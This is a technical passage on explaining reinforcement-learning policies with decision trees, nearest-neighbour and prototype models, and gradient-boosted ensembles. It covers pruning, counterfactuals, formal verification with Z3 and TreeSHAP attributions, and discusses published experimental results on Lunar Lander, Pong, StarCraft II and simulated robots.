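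CART's usual remedy is to grow a large tree first and cut it back afterwards. Breiman and colleagues judge a tree $T$ by

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \, |T|$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training states it gets wrong, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. Replacing the subtree $T_t$ below a node $t$ with a single leaf pays off once $\alpha$ exceeds

$$\frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}$$

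where $R(t)$ is the error share if $t$ becomes a leaf. Suppose the lander tree makes a second split to isolate the last "fire" state in the slow branch. It then has three leaves and no errors. Removing that split costs one error in ten and saves one leaf, so it goes when $\alpha$ passes 0.1. The split on speed survives until $\alpha$ reaches 0.3. The algorithm cuts the weakest branch first, then the next weakest, and the user picks a tree from the resulting series by checking each on data held back from training. GOSDT's objective has the same form, but GOSDT searches among all trees while pruning can only shorten the one that CART has grown.

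Pruning by error share gives every state equal weight. In Xiong and colleagues' log of 219,392 pairs, a branch that handles 200 states just before touchdown accounts for less than 0.1% of the errors the tree could make. Pruning may remove that branch even if the lander would crash without it.

Even a well-pruned tree can depend on which states happen to be in the log. With speed again left out of the table, CART puts rotation at the top, with a score of 0.163 against 0.137 for tilt. Deleting one "fire" state that falls in tilt's mixed branch and in rotation's first branch changes the scores to 0.149 for rotation and 0.198 for tilt. Tilt then moves to the top, and CART chooses every split below it from different groups of states. In long logs, such changes happen mostly near the leaves, where few states remain, but they can also happen at the top if two features move together, as height and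 speed do during a descent. Two researchers who record the same agent on different days could therefore publish trees that seem to describe different agents.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a surrogate can be trained on as many new examples as the researcher wants, provided the model it explains is available to label them and the researcher isn't limited to a fixed log. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016) uses this to choose a sample large enough to estimate each split's Gini score precisely, which makes the chosen splits more stable.

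### Rules, and the smallest change that alters an action

The path to one leaf is the simplest thing to read from a finished tree. Each test on the path is a condition, and together the conditions form a rule. If a path tests the same feature several times, the conditions merge into one interval. Even a path of 30 tests on Lunar Lander reduces to at most six intervals and two yes-or-no conditions.

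People often want to know why the agent didn't do something else. Bewley and Lawry answer this with a counterfactual, a nearby state in which the tree would choose differently. An appendix to Bewley and Lawry's 2020 preprint gives the procedure. Every leaf covers a box in the state space, with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each feature. For each leaf with a different action, the method finds the point of its box closest to the current state $s$, one feature at a time:

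$$s'^{(f)} = \begin{cases} u^{(f)} & \text{if } s^{(f)} > u^{(f)} \\ l^{(f)} & \text{if } s^{(f)} < l^{(f)} \\ s^{(f)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method scales each feature by its range in the log, finds the points that change the fewest features and returns the nearest of those. Suppose the lander would stop firing if its speed changed by 30% of its range, or if its speed and tilt each changed by 5% of theirs. The method returns the first point because it changes only one feature, although the second is much closer, at a distance of about 7%. Bewley and Lawry put the number of features before distance to keep explanations short. An engineer looking for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action would want the second point.

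In one example, a vehicle on a straight road is accelerating to the right, and the tree predicts that it would accelerate to the left if its speed were at least 0.045. This prediction describes the tree's behaviour. The method doesn't check whether the vehicle could reach such a state or whether the teacher would also accelerate to the left there.

### A map of the state space

The leaves divide the state space into boxes, each with one action. If the state has two features, a person can draw the boxes as a map and see the whole policy at once.

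Each test looks at one feature, so the boundaries run parallel to the axes, but many sensible policies have diagonal boundaries. For example, an agent might fire whenever its speed is greater than its height, with both scaled from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally common. A tree has to approximate this diagonal with a staircase. With $k$ equal steps, it disagrees with the agent on $1/(4k)$ of states, so 99% agreement takes 25 steps and 50 leaves. Halving the error doubles the number of leaves. A reader of those 50 leaves might never notice that the agent is just comparing two numbers. One diagonal test would express the rule exactly, and learners such as *CART-ELC* allow such tests, though one that combined all eight lander features would be hard to interpret.

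Copying a teacher exactly can also take far more leaves than the task needs, so a large surrogate does not show that the task is complicated. Vos and Verwer tested a tree learner that reproduces an optimal policy in every state. It needed 68 tests for a robot moving through a 5×5×5 grid, while their own method found a tree that performed equally well with seven. In 8 of their 13 small tasks, a tree of depth three came close to the best possible return.

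TripleTree, Bewley and Lawry's extension of CART, puts more information on the map. It records rewards and the order of events as well as states and actions, and stores three predictions in each leaf: the action, the future reward and how the state will change by the next step. To choose a split, it adds up the improvements in all three:

$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D}$$

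Each $Q$ is a reduction in impurity, each $I$ is the impurity of the whole log, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each prediction counts. With $\theta_A = 1$ and the other weights at zero, the splitting rule is plain CART. TripleTree also counts how often the agent moves from each leaf to every other leaf, so a reader can trace the agent's likely routes through the leaves.

On the road task, a tree with equal weights eventually predicted actions almost as well as one that considered only actions. It lost more accuracy when predicting future reward. The authors then recorded 100,000 steps of the highest-scoring agent in a public collection on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous throttles. They chose a tree with 450 leaves based on errors on separate data.

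Because 450 rules are too many to read, Bewley and Lawry averaged the leaves over two features at a time and drew the results. They also used the leaf-to-leaf counts to sketch typical flights. The drawings suggested that the agent handled the two sides differently, although the task is symmetric. It earned more when it approached from the left. From the right it swung wider and sometimes missed the pad, then had to shuffle along the ground into place. It also overshot when correcting a tilt to one side but not to the other. The agent's high average return did not reveal these differences. The flights are reconstructions from leaf averages, so the result is worth confirming by starting the real agent from mirrored positions. A plain ID3 or CART tree could have shown a lopsided pattern of actions, but not its effect on reward, because an ordinary behaviour log contains no rewards.

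### Checking a tree by proof

A computer can use a tree's structure even when the tree is too large for a person to follow. Each path is a list of simple inequalities, and standard programs can determine whether any state satisfies it. Bastani and colleagues used this in 2018 to verify their tree for toy Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen.

The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps. To try to prove that it never loses, the researchers combined its paths with the equations for the ball's motion. They then used the solver Z3 to search for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the ball fails to come back up within 40 steps, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

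Besides lengthening the paddle, the researchers repaired the tree itself. They identified a region where it took a clearly bad action and added one test at the top to choose a safer one. Z3 then found no losing state, and every check took less than five seconds. Such a targeted correction would be hard to make to a neural network. The original network did not lose from the state that Z3 had found earlier, so the fault was introduced by the surrogate tree, and 50 perfect games had not revealed it.

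A proof also depends on the model of the environment it uses. For a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right, a tree with a single test earned the maximum score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. The proof replaces the cart's true motion with a linear approximation.

For the Atari version of Pong, the researchers had no equations of motion, so they instead checked robustness, meaning how far every input can shift before the action changes. For a tree, this is close to searching for a counterfactual, with distance measured by the largest change in any one feature. The check took just under three seconds for each of five states on a much bigger tree, with 769 nodes. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though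 it was working to a coarser precision. The network it checked was trained separately for this test and was not the tree's teacher, and tools for verifying networks have improved since 2018.

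## What does a nearest-neighbour model offer as an explanation?

A k-nearest-neighbour model keeps the whole behaviour log and derives no rules from it, whereas a tree grown by ID3 or CART can be used without the log.

### Looking up a precedent

The method has four steps:

1. Store every logged pair $(s_i, a_i)$.
2. Choose a way to measure the distance between two states, and a number $k$.
3. For a new state $s$, find the $k$ stored states closest to it, $N_k(s)$.
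4. Take the most common action among them.

The usual distance is Euclidean, so steps 3 and 4 use

$$d(s, s_i) = \sqrt{\sum_f \left(s^{(f)} - s_i^{(f)}\right)^2}, \qquad \hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \in N_k(s)} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The explanation comes from step 3. Suppose the lander is low and falling fast, $k$ is 5, and the teacher fired the main engine in four of the five closest logged states. A person can look at those five states and see what the agent did in similar situations.

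*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends this kind of explanation to doctors because it shows which past patients the current one resembles, as well as which measurements matter. The paper says real patients make better examples because a doctor can open their records. Logged states have the same advantage because the teacher actually visited them and took the recorded actions, whereas a leaf of a tree also covers states the teacher never visited.

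With $k = 1$, unless the log contains different actions for identical states, the model matches the teacher on every state in its own log, because each state is its own nearest neighbour. A fair test therefore needs states that the model hasn't stored. Consecutive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so if a researcher splits the log at random, most test states will have a near-copy in the stored part. Holding back whole episodes avoids this. Near-copies also weaken the vote, since five neighbours may be successive frames of one episode and so amount to a single precedent.

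A larger $k$ reduces the effect of oddities in the log, but it can also erase rare behaviour. If the teacher fired a side engine in only three similar states and did nothing in all the states around them, a vote among seven neighbours will never choose the side engine there.

### What counts as similar

Everything depends on the distance, and the distance depends on the scale of each feature. Describe the lander by height and vertical speed alone, and suppose its current state is (0.50, −0.40). The log contains two cases:

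| Stored case | Height, speed | Teacher's action | Distance | Distance after halving the height scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, −0.10 | Do nothing | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.85, −0.38 | Fire | 0.351 | 0.176 |

In case A the lander is at almost the same height but falling much more slowly. In case B it is higher up but falling at almost the same speed. With $k = 1$, the model copies A and does nothing. Doubling the unit of height makes B the nearest case, so the model fires, even though the lander, the teacher and the log haven't changed. Shrinking the height values by 15% is enough to change the action. A CART tree doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a feature only rescales its thresholds.

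If the teacher responds mainly to speed, B is the better precedent, but anyone who knew that would already know part of what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A common compromise is to divide each feature by its range or standard deviation in the log. This removes the effect of units, but it gives every feature the same importance whether or not the teacher uses it. It also makes the distance depend on the teacher's habits. If a careful teacher rarely tilts, tilt has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes slight tilts count as large differences.

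Yes-or-no features add another difficulty. A leg contact is 0 or 1, so without rescaling, the states just before and just after touchdown are at least 1 apart, more than three times the distance between the current state and case A.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. If $n$ states are spread evenly over $d$ features, a box must cover a fraction $n^{-1/d}$ of each feature's range to contain one state on average. That fraction is 13% for the 219,392 states in Xiong and colleagues' log and the lander's six continuous features. With the same number of states, it would be 46% for the 16 numbers that Qian and colleagues extract from Atari screens, and 78% for the 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed for drones. The closest case could then differ a lot from the current state in almost every feature.

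The nearest and farthest cases also become harder to tell apart as the number of features grows. For random points with independent, uniformly distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 84% of its mean with two features and 17% with 50. The problem is smaller in real logs, because states cluster along the teacher's usual routes. There are therefore many good precedents for a routine descent but few for unusual situations.

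### Transparent one decision at a time

The claim that nearest neighbours are transparent holds up well for a single decision. Anyone can check the retrieved states, their distances and their actions, which fully determine the result. The model is also easy to correct, since deleting a bad case changes its behaviour only in nearby states.

A nearest-neighbour model has no rules to read, although Liu, Chen and Tan's 2023 paper on policy extraction groups it with decision trees as a model with structured, clear rules. With $k = 1$, each stored state determines the action throughout the region closer to it than to any other stored state, so the Lunar Lander policy could have up to 219,392 regions. To find out how the agent deals with drifting left, a person would have to query many states and generalise from the results, which they could also do with the original network.

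A few stored cases can sometimes express a policy that a tree needs many leaves to approximate. One example is the agent that fires whenever its speed is greater than its height, which a tree needs 50 leaves to match in 99% of states. Two stored cases match it exactly: "fire" at height 0.4 and speed 0.6, and "do nothing" at height 0.6 and speed 0.4. The points equally far from both cases lie on the diagonal where speed equals height, which is the agent's boundary. However, a reader who sees the two cases has to work out that the agent is comparing speed with height.

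Keeping the log also takes space. With eight features and an action per entry, the Lunar Lander log contains nearly two million numbers.

Finding a similar past case is also different from finding the cause of a decision. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, traced the choices of a simulated driving agent to the training experiences behind them. The agent stored its Q-values in a table, so the researchers could repeat its recorded training exactly while leaving out chosen experiences. In one state, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. During training, it had once driven straight on from that state and left the road. When the researchers removed that experience, the agent chose to drive straight on.

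In 46 of the 47 decisions examined this way, removing a few bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the agent take the action it had rejected. The median number of experiences was one. In 29 of the 46 cases, these were earlier attempts at the rejected action in the same state. A nearest-neighbour search through the finished agent's behaviour log would return other occasions when the agent steered left and braked. The mistake it learned this from happened during training, so it wouldn't be in that log.

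### Neighbours and trees in StarCraft II

Liu, Chen and Tan compared nearest-neighbour models with decision trees on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The 3m task has three marines on each side, and 8m has eight. The teacher was QMIX, a method for training teams of agents. The researchers used the same extraction procedure, which rewards agreement with the teacher, to fit a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They trained each surrogate ten times and tested it over 20 battles each time. They call fidelity "consistency".

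| Surrogate | Win rate, 3m | Consistency, 3m | Win rate, 8m | Consistency, 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.240 | 0.791 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.643 | 0.774 |
| Support vector machine | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.788 | 0.769 |

On 3m, the neighbour model was best on both measures. On 8m, it won far more often than the tree but agreed with the teacher slightly less often. The support vector machine won most often there and agreed least. According to the paper, replacing the tree improved both reward and consistency, but its figures support this only for the neighbour model on 3m. Consistency fell with both replacements on 8m, and the support vector machine earned slightly less reward than the tree on 3m.

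Liu, Chen and Tan attribute the improvement to the limited expressive power of trees. This can't fully explain the result on 8m, where the tree copied the teacher's choices at least as well as the others. The consistency scores on 8m differ by only about two percentage points, so it is safer to treat them as a tie. The tree's errors were probably more damaging, as discussed in a later section.

The neighbour model's biggest lead over the tree came on the task with more inputs, so having many features doesn't always ruin its performance. It is hard to learn more from the comparison because the paper doesn't report $k$, the distance metric or the feature scaling.

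### Control by precedent

Robotics researchers also use stored cases to control machines, usually by imitating demonstrations. *REGENT* (2024) describes the simplest version, Retrieve and Play, which finds the nearest stored state and repeats its action. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (2021) instead averages the actions of several neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. Averaging assumes that similar observations call for similar actions. If half the neighbours' actions go left around an obstacle and half go right, the average action goes straight into it.

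Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, tested both approaches on simulated robots. These are the average returns over 100 trials:

| Policy | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case only | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
| Weighted neighbours | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Neural network, behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
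| Their method, DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

Copying the nearest case did worst on every robot, and weighted neighbours beat the network only on HalfCheetah. DARP gives a neural network each neighbour's state and action, and the difference between that state and the current one. The network outputs an adjusted action for each neighbour, and DARP averages these actions. DARP performed poorly with random neighbours in a block-stacking test, so the choice of neighbours matters. But a person who sees the neighbours can no longer work out the action without running the network.

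*Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (2023) combines precedent and network in a way that is easier to follow:

$$f(s) = e^{-\lambda d}\, a' + L\left(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\right) \sigma(g(s))$$

Here $a'$ is the action of the nearest stored state, $d$ is the distance to that state, $g$ is a neural network, $\sigma$ squashes the network's output, and $L$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The policy copies $a'$ at zero distance, and the weight on $a'$ falls to half when $\lambda d$ reaches 0.69. One can therefore check how much the stored case contributes to each action.

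A learned measure of similarity can make simple copying work much better. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. A nearest-neighbour search on raw camera images found the right demonstration every time, but the robot completed the task in 63.3% of trials. With a neural encoder trained to identify similar images, a lookup policy succeeded in every trial.

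A nearest-neighbour model can also show when a state has no good precedent. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback. An ordinary tree gives no such warning, because it assigns every state to a leaf. However, He and colleagues report that the threshold needs careful tuning.

They compared their lookup policy with a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. The diffusion policy also seemed to behave like a lookup table. Even when they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, it produced a sequence very close to one from its training data. For a teacher like this, pointing to a stored demonstration may come close to describing what the network does. But the experiments used small data sets, and a network trained on far more demonstrations may generalise instead of replaying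 them.

### Explaining a decision by past outcomes

Ordinary neighbours show what the teacher did but not how well it turned out. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a log that also records rewards, and base each decision on the outcomes of a small set of past cases. They argue that Euclidean distance is a poor way to compare whole histories of observations and actions. They therefore train a network to turn a situation and a candidate action into a point $b$, arranged so that the expected outcome is a linear function of $b$. The method then expresses that point as a weighted mix of logged cases and applies the same weights to their outcomes:

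$$b \approx \sum_c w_c\, b_c, \qquad \hat v = \sum_c w_c\, v_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

If the model represents firing the engine as a mix of two logged cases, weighted 60% to one that returned 200 points and 40% to one that returned 150, it estimates the action's value at 180. The policy discards candidate actions that the logged cases can't reproduce closely enough, then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimate.

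On a difficult version of a pendulum-balancing task with 100,000 logged steps, the method scored −1.4, where zero is best. A controller that used one nearest neighbour scored −557, and one that used several scored −849. Both did worse than the average behaviour in the log, which scored −308. In a separate test, when Sun and colleagues stopped discarding poorly supported actions, their method's score fell from about −1 to −853.

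They also imitated clinicians' decisions about oxygen therapy, using records of more than 6,000 hospital patients, and were about as accurate as a neural network. When a decision was close, the supporting cases included patients who had received different treatments, so the reader could see that the prediction was uncertain. The method does base its decisions on these cases, but a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

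### A handful of prototypes

Another way to make a log manageable is to replace it with a few representative states, called prototypes. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, explained agents for Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros. with between 12 and 42 prototypes per agent. A neural encoder $h$ converts each screen into numbers, and the surrogate adds up evidence for each action $a$:

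$$e^a(s) = \sum_j w^a_j \exp\left(-\beta\, \lVert h(s) - p_j \rVert\right)$$

where $p_j$ is a prototype and $w^a_j$ is how strongly it supports the action. The action with the most evidence wins. The encoder first learns which screens look alike, and a further layer learns which situations call for the same action. As a result, a pipe and a hole can count as similar because Mario jumps over both.

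ProtoX matched its teachers in 93% to 96% of test states. VIPER trees matched them in 45% on Pong and 31% on Seaquest, but the trees used features that the researchers had extracted from the screens, while ProtoX learned its own. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether prototypes match a teacher better than trees do. ProtoX's fidelity was lower when the teacher changed its action, at 84% on Pong and 87% on Seaquest, and these are often the moments that a person most wants to understand.

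Ragodos and colleagues also trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and runs into the first enemy. ProtoX compared the moment of death to a prototype from the start of the level, and a map of the important pixels highlighted the sky. They concluded that the agent looked only at the sky. But the map shows which pixels affect ProtoX's similarity score, not which ones affect the agent's decision. ProtoX needs little information about enemies to imitate an agent that never jumps, so its score might not depend on them even if the agent's decisions do.

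In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) build prototypes into the agent itself. Their method, PW-Net, keeps the trained network's encoder but replaces the network's final layer with a comparison to examples chosen by people. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) select the examples automatically, one per action. On Lunar Lander, the agent with automatic prototypes averaged 218 points, against 215 for the original network. With the same encoder but cluster centres as prototypes, the score fell to −423. Four well-chosen states can therefore be enough for a good landing, but only because the encoder already extracts most of the information needed to choose an action.

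Vamshi and Yang also asked two groups of 25 people to predict whether a simulated racing car would drive safely. One group had seen the prototypes, and the other had received no explanation. The groups gave similar ratings on familiar tracks, but on altered tracks where the car failed, the people who had seen the prototypes were better at predicting the failure. Because the comparison group had no explanation, the study can't show whether prototypes work better than, say, a small decision tree.

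The agent in *This State Looks Like That*, a 2026 paper, trains with prototypes from the start instead of copying a trained teacher. Each prototype has its own distribution over actions, and the agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. It performed as well as the standard version of its learning algorithm on continuous control tasks, including a lunar landing.

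Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that prototype-based image classifiers can give the same explanation for inputs with different predictions. The explanation lists only the prototypes that contributed most, and the others can change the prediction. A plain nearest-neighbour vote avoids this problem because two states with the same $k$ neighbours always get the same action.

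## Are gradient-boosted trees transparent?

A few logged states can explain a nearest-neighbour model's decision, and one path of tests can explain a CART tree's. Neither is enough to explain a gradient-boosted model's decision, because every tree in the model contributes a number and the action depends on the totals.

### A model made of corrections

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out gradient boosting as a general recipe. For an agent with two actions, "fire" and "do nothing", it works like this:

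1. Give every state the same starting score, chosen to match how often the teacher fires in the log.
2. Turn each state's score into a probability of firing. Subtract that probability from 1 if the teacher fired there, or from 0 if it did nothing. The result is the residual, the part of the teacher's behaviour that the model still gets wrong.
3. Fit a small regression tree to the residuals.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to each state's score.
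5. Return to step 2, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

After $M$ rounds the score of a state and its probability of "fire" are

$$F_M(s) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(s), \qquad p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_M(s)}}$$

where $h_m(s)$ is the number in the leaf that $s$ reaches in tree $m$, and $\nu$ is the fraction from step 4, called the learning rate.

Take the ten lander states again, six with "fire" and four with "do nothing". The starting score is the log-odds, $\ln(6/4) = 0.405$, which gives every state a probability of 0.6. The residuals are therefore 0.4 for each "fire" state and −0.6 for each "do nothing" state. A tree with one split does best by testing speed, as CART and ID3 did. The value in each of its leaves is

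$$h = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for "fire" and 0 for "do nothing". The five fast states give $2.0 / 1.2 = +1.667$ and the five slow ones $-2.0 / 1.2 = -1.667$. (Friedman works with half the log-odds, which halves all these numbers but leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree moves the fast states to a score of 0.572 and a firing probability of 0.64. It moves the slow states to 0.239 and 0.56, so the model still chooses "fire" for them, although the teacher did nothing in four of the five. Two more trees with the same split lower the slow states' probability to 0.52 and then 0.49, at which point the model chooses "do nothing". CART expresses the same rule with a single test, whereas the boosted model needs the sum of a constant and three trees, none of which outputs an action.

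When there are more than two actions, the model keeps a separate score for each. Every round adds one tree per action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(s) = \frac{e^{F_k(s)}}{\sum_l e^{F_l(s)}}$$

Firing the main engine can become more likely because one of its trees raised its score, or because a tree for "do nothing" lowered the score for doing nothing. Someone who reads only the main engine's trees will miss the second cause.

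With a learning rate of 1, the model would need far fewer trees. In the example, one tree would take the slow group from 0.6 to 0.22. But smaller learning rates usually give better predictions. Friedman tested this on 5,000 noisy examples of a function with ten inputs, using trees with 11 leaves. At a learning rate of 1, the best model had 15 trees, and its average error was 48% of the error from always predicting the best constant. At 0.125, the error fell to 32%, but the model needed 146 trees. Friedman could not explain why smaller rates help so much, and the benefit may be smaller for a log without noise, such as one from a deterministic teacher.

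### How many trees are too many?

Friedman called boosted trees interpretable but also presented separate tools for interpreting them. Later researchers disagree. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, Brown and Petrik suggest measuring interpretability by counting nodes. By that measure, a few small trees could be as easy to interpret as one slightly deeper tree. Liu and colleagues list boosting among the "fully transparent" models without limiting the size of the ensemble, and their description of the baseline gives neither the number nor the depth of its trees. In a bachelor thesis at TU Delft, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) describes ensembles of hundreds or thousands of trees as "globally opaque", and on the thesis poster calls them "complete black boxes".

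Much of this disagreement is about size. Brown and Petrik are describing a handful of small trees, while Polenciuc's ensemble has 1,000 trees of depth six, which can hold 64,000 leaves and require 6,000 comparisons for one decision, so both descriptions can be correct. The label "fully transparent" is harder to defend because it is applied regardless of size. Liu and colleagues also attribute BET's transparency partly to its lack of ambiguous intermediate variables. The running total in a boosted model seems to be such a variable, because halfway through the sum it is a precise number that doesn't correspond to anything about the lander or the task.

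Brown and Petrik tested boosting in two ways. One was imitation, in which they recorded a trained agent and fitted an ensemble of CART trees to its actions. On cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the ensemble lasted the full 200 steps in every episode. The neural network it imitated did not, and they suspect that the network had overfitted. On mountain car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the ensemble did as well as the agent it imitated. They acknowledge that both tasks are very simple.

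Brown and Petrik also trained ensembles directly from reward, adding a tree after each batch of episodes. On cart-pole, these ensembles came close to the maximum only after 8,000 to 10,000 episodes, whereas the network reached it at around episode 400. Because the ensemble kept growing, they tried capping the number of trees and training each new tree partly on the predictions of the old one it replaced. Performance dropped once the replacements began, at episode 4,000, and never really recovered. Imitation avoids much of this difficulty because the log already contains the right answers. But they don't report the number or depth of the trees in the imitating ensembles, so readers can't check whether those trees were few and small enough to meet the condition.

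Counting nodes can also understate how complex a boosted ensemble is. Ten trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature have only 20 leaves in total, but those leaves can combine in 1,024 ways, and a single tree would need up to 1,024 leaves to cover the same combinations.

A boosted model with a thousand one-split trees may be easier to read than one with 20 deep trees. A tree with one split depends on one feature, so a reader can add up all the trees that test vertical speed and draw the sum as a single curve. A Lunar Lander model made of such trees reduces to eight curves per action, whether it has 50 trees or 5,000. Trees of depth two involve pairs of features, which a person can still draw as maps. At depth six, one leaf can depend on six features at once, and there is no comparable way to draw the whole model.

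The number of trees matters more when a computer has to answer questions about the model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation. One task is to check whether holding a given set of features at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever the other features do. An algorithm can do this quickly for a single tree, but for an ensemble the problem is coNP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding the fewest features that would have to change to alter the decision is also easy for one tree and hard for many. Shrinking the trees to a fixed small size doesn't remove the difficulty, but limiting the ensemble to a small number of trees does for several kinds of explanation. These results concern worst-case computing time, not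 how well people understand the models. They do bear on verification, because proving that a lander always fires in some region requires answering a question of this kind.

### One large tree against a thousand small ones

Polenciuc's comparison builds on Koirala and Fleming (2024), in *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed record that includes rewards. The aim is a high return, so the record need not come from a good agent, and there may be no teacher worth explaining. Koirala and Fleming use XGBoost, a fast version of gradient boosting that also penalises trees for having many leaves or large leaf values. One of their methods minimises

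$$J(\pi) = \sum_{n} \left(a_n - \pi(s_n)\right)^2 \tilde{R}_n^{\,p}$$

where $\tilde{R}_n$ is the future reward after step $n$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $p$ sets how strongly training favours steps that led to high reward. At $p = 0$ every step counts equally, and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning with boosted trees.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the weights made a large difference when the data was saved during the training of a mediocre agent. The weighted trees scored 84, on a scale where 100 represents expert performance, while cloning scored 23 with boosted trees and 30 with a neural network. With expert data, all three scored about 111. Boosted trees took about ten seconds to train on the expert Hopper data with an ordinary processor, while a network called Decision Transformer took 48 minutes with a graphics processor.

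Koirala and Fleming also describe a version whose inputs include the time step and a target for the remaining return. They typically use 100 trees of depth 11 for the weighted method and 1,000 trees of depth six for the version with a target. They call the policies explainable because one can rank the features by how much the trees rely on them. On Hopper, for example, the angle and angular velocity of the foot joint ranked highest. This ranking helps show which features the policy responds to, but not what the robot does at any particular angle.

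Polenciuc kept the version with a target return, and replaced the 1,000 boosted trees with one CART tree. The test covered nine data sets from three simulated robots. These are the average scores of the best trees within each size limit:

| Model | Size limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CART, small | Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| CART, medium | Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| CART, large | Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
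| CART, unbounded | Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| XGBoost | 1,000 trees of depth 6 | 76.8 |

The trees that a person could check in full reached about 10% and 14% of the boosted score. Only the unbounded trees came close to it, and Polenciuc considers those black boxes for practical purposes. Getting a high return on these tasks therefore means choosing between an unbounded CART tree and boosted trees. Both are too large to read as a whole, though single decisions are easier to trace in the CART tree.

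The averages combine widely different results across tasks. On one Hopper data set, a single tree scored 79.9 and boosting scored 66.0. On a data set for the two-legged Walker robot, the tree scored 32.9 and boosting scored 86.2. The comparison also favours CART somewhat, because Polenciuc tried many tree settings and reported the best results but used only one setting for XGBoost, so the true gap may well be larger.

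The performance of these trees was also unstable, which can't be seen from their size. They take the target return as an input, and it falls as the robot collects reward, so the same physical state can lead to different actions at different times. On one Hopper data set, with a target of 0.85, the score of an unbounded CART tree ranged from 13.6 to 97.8 depending on the random seed. For one seed, raising the target from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the score from 58.6 to 113.5. Anyone can trace the tests in such a tree but would struggle to predict how well it will perform. A surrogate fitted only to states and actions avoids this source of instability because it has no target input.

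### Adding a second explanation

People who use large boosted models usually rely on a separate method to explain individual predictions. A common choice is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's score. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

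where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the score one would expect when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula averages the change that feature $i$ makes over every order in which one could learn the features.

The time needed to compute this directly grows exponentially with the number of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a faster method for trees, now called TreeSHAP. A feature's attribution for a sum of trees is the sum of its attributions for each tree, so the algorithm can process one tree at a time. Within a tree, it tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would reach each leaf. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), this reduces the worst-case running time for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves, depth $D$ and $M$ features from the order of $TLM2^M$ to $TLD^2$. At depth six, $D^2$ is 36, while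 $M2^M$ is 2,048 for the lander's eight features and about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ for 50 features, such as those Farooq and Iqbal designed for their drones.

Bassan and colleagues prove that Shapley values are hard to compute for an ensemble's final choice. This doesn't contradict the point above, because TreeSHAP divides up the score before the model makes that choice. For an agent, TreeSHAP can therefore show which features raised the main engine's score, but not directly why that score was higher than the others. Subtracting one action's attributions from another's explains the gap between their scores.

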